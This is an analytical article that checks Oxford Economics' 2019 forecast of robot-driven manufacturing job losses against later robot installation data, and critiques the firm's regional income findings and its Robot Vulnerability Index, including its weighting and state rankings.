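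To reach 20 million instead, factories would have to install about 3.3 million robots a year, four times what the IFR expects for 2029. Alongside its excerpts, Asian Robotics Review includes a similarly large forecast by the investment firm ARK, that companies would buy 3.4 million robots in 2025 at under $11,000 each. The actual number of installations was 603,000, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026).

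Better robots could still bring job losses closer to the forecast, and the IFR expects artificial intelligence and machine vision to create new uses for them. But if there are 7.7 million robots in 2030, each added robot would have to displace 3.7 workers, more than twice what Oxford Economics estimated, for losses to reach 20 million.

### Was the adoption forecast on target?

In December 2024, before the latest of these figures, Lambert reviewed the forecast and wrote that the prediction of rapid adoption in manufacturing "was on target". He cited the rise in robot density, particularly in China and South Korea, and the spread of collaborative robots, which work alongside people, but gave no figures for the robot stock.

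Oxford Economics' summaries give no yearly path for the robot stock, so any comparison before 2030 has to assume one. The simplest assumption is steady percentage growth over the 12 years from the end of 2018 to the end of 2030. Under the current-trajectory scenario, China would then have had about 1.9 million robots at the end of 2024, halfway through. It had 2,027,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The rest of the world would have had about 3.5 million but had 2.6 million.

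Lambert was right about China, at least against the lower of the two projections. Elsewhere the forecast was much too high. The firm expected robots to take 1.7 million jobs in the United States, which corresponds to more than a million added robots. American factories installed 34,000 in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *China Outpaces Rest of World in Working Robots*, and almost 38,500 in 2025. Twelve years at the 2025 rate would add about 460,000, before subtracting any that wear out. In South Korea, one of Lambert's two examples, yearly installations have been about 31,000 since 2019. The forecast job losses there imply half a million extra robots by 2030, but 12 years at that pace would add only 370,000, again before subtracting those that wear out.

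China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, so even if none were retired, it ended the year with no more than 2.4 million. To reach 8 million by 2030, its stock would have to grow by about 27 percent a year. It grew almost that fast in the three years to 2024, when it doubled, at a rate of 26 percent a year. But Popa reports that the IFR expects annual installations in China to grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029. If they grew by 10 percent a year through 2030 and no robots were retired, China would have 4.8 million.

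### Jobs at risk and jobs lost

The 2019 study predated generative AI, and Lambert did admit in writing that the firm had underestimated how quickly such systems would mature and feed back into robotics. He no longer considered jobs in finance, journalism or healthcare diagnostics safe. The forecast does not cover those jobs because it was built on counts of factory robots.

In February 2026 Oxford Economics published a study that scored more than 800 occupations and found 20 percent of American jobs, or more than 30 million, highly vulnerable. That is far more than the 1.7 million American losses in the 2019 forecast, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2026 study measures technical potential, meaning how much of the work machines could do. It doesn't forecast how many employers will buy the machines, when they will do so, or how many affected workers will lose their jobs rather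 than do them differently. In 2019 Oxford Economics tried to answer the first two questions by projecting robot numbers, and the third by estimating 1.6 jobs lost per robot.

Estimates of the share of jobs that are vulnerable also vary widely between studies. The firm's own 2021 post quoted research that put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk. A company may not automate a vulnerable job for decades because a person costs less than the equipment, so the 20 percent figure is not evidence for or against the 2019 forecast.

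## Which regions lose most: the income gap and the Robot Vulnerability Index

Job losses averaged 1.6 per robot, but Logistics Manager reports that one more robot displaced 2.2 manufacturing workers in lower-income regions and 1.3 in higher-income ones. "Lower-income" here means poorer than other regions of the same country. Oxford Economics compared regions within advanced economies, and its own example was England's north-south divide. *The robots are definitely coming and will make the world a more unequal place*, a newspaper column archived by News Sniffer, refers instead to lower-income regions "of the world", which suggests a contrast between poor countries and rich ones.

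The Society of Professional Economists gave its 2019/20 Rybczynski Prize to an essay by Oxford Economics' Edward Cone, Richard Holt and Michael Zielenziger on how robots affect regional inequalities. In *Rybczynski prize-winning essay* (2020), the firm describes the poorer regions as losing "twice the number of jobs, per robot". The "almost twice" on the firm's report page is more accurate, because the ratio of 2.2 to 1.3 is about 1.7. The economists warned in their essay that governments would come under pressure to spread the gains from robots more evenly.

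The essay sorts regions by residents' income, but the firm's public summaries don't give the dividing line between lower-income and higher-income regions. They also leave out the year of the income data. If the firm used incomes from late in the period, some regions would be in the lower-income group partly because losing factory jobs had made them poorer, and those job losses are what the regression was meant to explain.

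Nor do the summaries give a margin of error for either estimate or for the gap between them. Suppose each estimate had a standard error (the usual measure of how far it might stray by chance) of 0.4. If the errors were independent, the gap of 0.9 would have a standard error of

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57,

and a gap that large would turn up by chance more than one time in ten. With standard errors of 0.2, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Readers have no way of knowing which case is closer to the truth.

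### Income and skill

Oxford Economics attributes the gap to factories in poorer regions having more of their workers in routine jobs, which robots can take over more easily. Dent-Spargo gives the firm's figures from the UK Labour Force Survey. Machine operatives and "elementary" workers, who do simple tasks such as packing and carrying, make up about 33 percent of manufacturing workers in Britain's lower-income regions and 22 percent in its higher-income ones. The firm argues that this difference developed as cities in poorer regions competed for factories by offering cheaper labour for less skilled work.

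The British figures are about large enough to make this plausible. If robots displaced only operatives and elementary workers, and did so in proportion to their share of the workforce, a loss of 1.3 jobs per robot in richer regions would imply

1.3 × 33/22 = 1.95

in poorer ones. That covers about seven-tenths of the gap. But the assumption is generous, because robots also displace welders and other skilled workers, and the more of them they displace, the less the difference in routine work can explain. The survey figures also come from one country, while the estimates cover many.

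Oxford Economics split its regions by income and then proposed skill as the reason poorer regions lose more jobs to robots. But poorer regions differ from richer ones in other ways too. They may have different industries, older plants or fewer growing firms nearby to take on more staff when robots make production cheaper. An economist could test the skill explanation by adding each region's share of routine jobs to the regression. If skill were the cause, most of the gap in job losses between poorer and richer regions should disappear. The firm mentions no such test in its summaries, yet it treats the explanation as settled on its report page, where it says robots lead to almost twice as many job losses "in lower-skilled regions".

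Training would help if low skills cause the extra losses, but would do much less if the cause is the local mix of industries.

### Losses per robot and total losses

A region's total job loss also depends on how many robots its factories install. In an invented example, a richer region adds 2,000 robots and loses 1.3 jobs per robot, or 2,600 jobs, while a poorer region adds 1,000 robots and loses 2.2 jobs per robot, or 2,200 jobs. The richer region loses more jobs, but if it has 200,000 factory workers and the poorer region has 100,000, it loses a smaller share of its factory jobs, 1.3 percent compared with 2.2 percent.

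Something similar may have happened in the firm's own data. The overall average of 1.6 jobs lost per robot is a third of the way from the richer regions' 1.3 to the lower-income regions' 2.2. If it is a simple average over robots, a third of the robots went to lower-income regions. For every 100 robots across all regions, the lower-income regions then lost 73 jobs and the richer ones 87. This split is only rough, because a regression average may not weight every robot equally.

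Logistics Manager reports that the 20 million job losses forecast for 2030 would fall mainly in lower-income regions. At the published rates of job loss per robot, this would happen only if those regions received more than 37 percent of the new robots. That is possible, but low wages make it less likely, because a robot saves its owner less money where labour is cheap.

In a radio interview quoted by AIwire, Lambert emphasized where the losses fall more than their number. He said the hardest-hit places were likely to already have higher unemployment and slower wage growth. Displaced workers there have fewer other jobs to go to, so even a smaller number of losses could do more lasting damage.

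### How the index works

The regression sorts regions into only two groups. To rank them individually, Oxford Economics built the Robot Vulnerability Index, which covers the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and Australia. WRAL TechWire (2019) gives the definitions of its three indicators, which have equal weights:

- **Dependence on manufacturing:** the share of the region's jobs that are in manufacturing. A higher share raises the score.
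- **"Future readiness":** how intensively the region's manufacturers use robots, allowing for the type of manufacturing and compared with international competitors. Heavier robot use lowers the score.
- **Productivity:** how productive the region's manufacturing workers are compared with the national average. Higher productivity lowers the score.

In effect, then,

score = (dependence + robot shortfall + productivity shortfall) / 3.

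The three indicators come in different units, so the firm must have converted them to a common scale before averaging. Its public summaries don't describe how. A common method is to subtract the lowest region's value and divide by the range, so that every indicator runs from 0 to 1. The published American scores, from 0.17 to 0.58, would fit such a scale. With this method, if one region depends on factories far more than any other, the rest bunch together near zero on that indicator, which then affects their relative scores less than its one-third weight suggests.

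The index treats having fewer robots as a sign of greater vulnerability, whereas studies of past job losses found that the places most exposed to robots lost the most work. The difference arises because the index is about future losses. A region whose factories already have many robots has been through much of the change, while one that lags behind its foreign competitors still has it to come. Vision Systems Design's *Oxford Economics study on robotics and industrial automation suggests loss of 20M* (2019) also reports that fewer robots mean greater vulnerability.

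This reasoning assumes that lagging regions will catch up, but they may not if their plants are too small or their wages too low for robots to be profitable. Their factories could instead lose business to more automated rivals abroad, and those regions would then lose jobs to competition rather than to their own robots. The name "future readiness" fits this danger better, although the firm presents the index as a measure of exposure to robots being installed.

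It is also unclear how the firm measured robot use in each region, since the IFR publishes no regional counts. If it divided each industry's national figure among the regions, it would be assuming that Louisiana's chemical plants have as many robots per worker as the average American chemical plant. The indicator would then show whether Louisiana specialises in industries where America lags in robot use, not how automated Louisiana's own plants are.

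### The rankings

10/12 Industry Report's *Robots are coming for manufacturing jobs* gives the highest and lowest American scores.

| Most vulnerable | Score | Least vulnerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 0.58 | Hawaii | 0.17 |
| Oregon | 0.58 | Washington, D.C. | 0.18 |
| Texas | 0.50 | Nevada | 0.25 |
| Indiana | 0.46 | Florida | 0.25 |
| North Carolina | 0.46 | Vermont | 0.26 |

According to Audacy, tourism explains some of the low scores, and reliance on financial and business services also lowers a score. Michigan is not in the top five even though it had far more robots than any other state. Fortune (2017) cites a count by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, of nearly 28,000 robots there, or 12 percent of the national total.

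The same count puts 13 percent of America's 233,305 robots, or about 30,000, in the West. Money's *Half of America's Robot Workforce Is Located in Just 10 States* lists 17,844 of them in California, which leaves only about 12,500 for Oregon and all the other western states. Indiana had 19,451 robots, the third-highest number in the country, but still came joint fourth for vulnerability. Having many robots doesn't by itself make a state less vulnerable on the index, because the index allows for the type of industry and also counts the state's dependence on factories.

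The productivity indicator is harder to reconcile with the ranking. Manufacturing provides a little over 7 percent of jobs in Texas and nearly 10 percent in North Carolina, yet Texas has the higher vulnerability score, so it must do worse on robot use, productivity or both. According to InnovationMap's *Automation nation*, Texas manufacturers produced more than $226 billion of output in 2017 and employed about 880,900 people the following year, or roughly $257,000 per worker. That doesn't look low, probably in large part because refineries and chemical plants need few workers for their output. Either Texas scores very badly on robot use, or Oxford Economics measured productivity in a way that allows for the mix of industries.

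There is a similar doubt about Oregon's score. Business Insider India's *This map shows how vulnerable every state is to a robot takeover* (2019) describes the state's manufacturing as among the most productive in the country. Its evidence is that manufacturing made up 20 percent of the state's GDP, which measures the size of the sector, not output per worker. But if the description is right, Oregon's score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard to explain. The score is the average of three indicators, so they must add up to 1.74. If the productivity shortfall were zero, the other two would have to average 0.87.

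Explanations of Oregon's rank also differ on which part of the state is responsible. *Where the Robots Will Land* attributes the rank to factories in the Willamette Valley, near Portland. In a passage that AIwire quotes, Oxford Economics instead names "the high desert of Eastern Oregon", on the other side of the Cascade mountains. A single score for the whole state can't show which area is more vulnerable.

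The firm mentions Eastern Oregon alongside Cumbria in north-west England and Franche-Comté in eastern France. It describes them as places some distance from their countries' wealthier districts, often containing towns with a long manufacturing history. South Australia also ranks high for vulnerability. London, Paris, Seoul and Tokyo rank low, as do the regions around Toulouse, Grenoble, Munich and Stuttgart. Stuttgart, the home of Mercedes-Benz and Porsche, has many factories, so its low ranking suggests that heavy robot use and high productivity can outweigh dependence on manufacturing.

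### How the weights affect the ranking

Oxford Economics chose to weight the three indicators equally, but its summaries give no evidence that they matter equally for job losses. Two invented regions show how much the results can depend on the weights. Northport has many factories, but they are fairly modern. Southvale's few factories have hardly any robots and low productivity. Each indicator runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean greater vulnerability.

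| | Northport | Southvale |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on manufacturing | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Robot shortfall | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Productivity shortfall | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score with half the weight on dependence | 0.60 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, Southvale ranks as more vulnerable than Northport. If dependence gets half the weight and the other two measures get a quarter each, Northport ranks higher, though nothing in either region has changed.

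Some of the real rankings are close enough that a modest change in the weights could reverse them. Texas leads Indiana and North Carolina by 0.04, equivalent to a difference of 0.12 on one indicator. Oxford Economics called Indiana "equally vulnerable", in a passage quoted in The Hayride's *New report says residents in Texas, Louisiana, North Carolina could lose their jobs*. Hawaii and Louisiana are much further apart, so a modest change would be unlikely to reverse their order.

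Equal weights may also skew the index. Factories with few robots tend to be less productive, so the indicators for robot use and productivity partly measure the same thing. Together they make up two-thirds of the score, so having old-fashioned factories raises a region's score more than having many factories.

Adding the indicators together causes another problem. The number of jobs a region loses is a product:

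jobs lost = factory workers × new robots per worker × jobs lost per robot

If any of these is zero, the region loses nothing. But the index is an average, so a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another, and a region with almost no factories can still get up to two-thirds of the maximum score from the other two indicators. Washington, D.C., which has hardly any manufacturing, scores slightly higher than Hawaii.

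### Reading a score

The index ranks states, not workers, and a state can rank high because it has many factory jobs, even if each of them is fairly safe. Its inputs include no dates and no forecast of robot purchases, so it can't be used to calculate the probability of losing a job. A score of 0.58 doesn't mean that a factory worker in Louisiana has a 58 percent chance of losing a job to a robot, or that the state will lose 58 percent of its factory jobs. Some coverage went further than the index supports, such as The Hayride's warning that workers in three of the high-scoring states might face the greatest risk of being replaced by 2030.

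A region's score can't be converted into a number of lost jobs, because the region's size isn't part of the score. Texas, which has 880,900 factory workers, could lose more jobs than Oregon despite its lower score. A vulnerable state may also be gaining factory jobs. Harris County, which includes Houston, added 11,592 manufacturing jobs between December 2016 and December 2018, more than any other American county, according to Economic Innovation Group research cited by InnovationMap. When the index came out, the jobs site Monster.com listed nearly 6,000 manufacturing openings in North Carolina, according to WRAL TechWire.

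The index also has no indicator for income or skill, although low productivity may partly stand in for both. A poor seaside region with a few small factories could therefore score low, even though the firm estimates that each robot installed there would displace 2.2 workers, compared with 1.3 in a richer region.

Comparisons between countries are even riskier. The firm measures productivity against each country's own average, so a region 10 percent below the German average rates the same on productivity as one 10 percent below the British average, even if the German workers produce more. If it also scaled the indicators separately for each country, scores of 0.5 in Japan and France would be even less comparable. Other research does compare places across borders, including an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development finding, cited by the South China Morning Post, that the share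 of jobs at risk was far higher in western Slovakia than around Oslo.

### Testing the ranking

No one appears to have published a test of the 2019 ranking against later employment in the same regions. Lambert's five-year review for Oxford Economics (2024) described robots as arriving "ahead of schedule", but that is a judgement about the technology, not about whether Oregon or Cumbria fared worse than other places. The firm's newer work on vulnerability doesn't test the ranking either, because it rates occupations instead of regions. CBS News quotes it as giving transport and logistics the highest potential for automation outside agriculture, so a map based on it would highlight different places, such as warehouse districts, many of which have few factories.

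A fair test would be difficult because it would have to compare high-scoring and low-scoring regions of the same country and separate the effect of robots from those of the pandemic, tariffs and changes in demand. In the United States, the effect may also be small. At about 36,000 installations a year, American factories would have added some 216,000 robots from 2020 to 2025, before subtracting any that wore out. At 1.6 jobs lost per robot, that is fewer than 350,000 jobs, or less than 3 percent of the country's manufacturing workforce, spread over 50 states. Even if the ranking were exactly right, the difference between Louisiana and Vermont could easily be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in factory employment.
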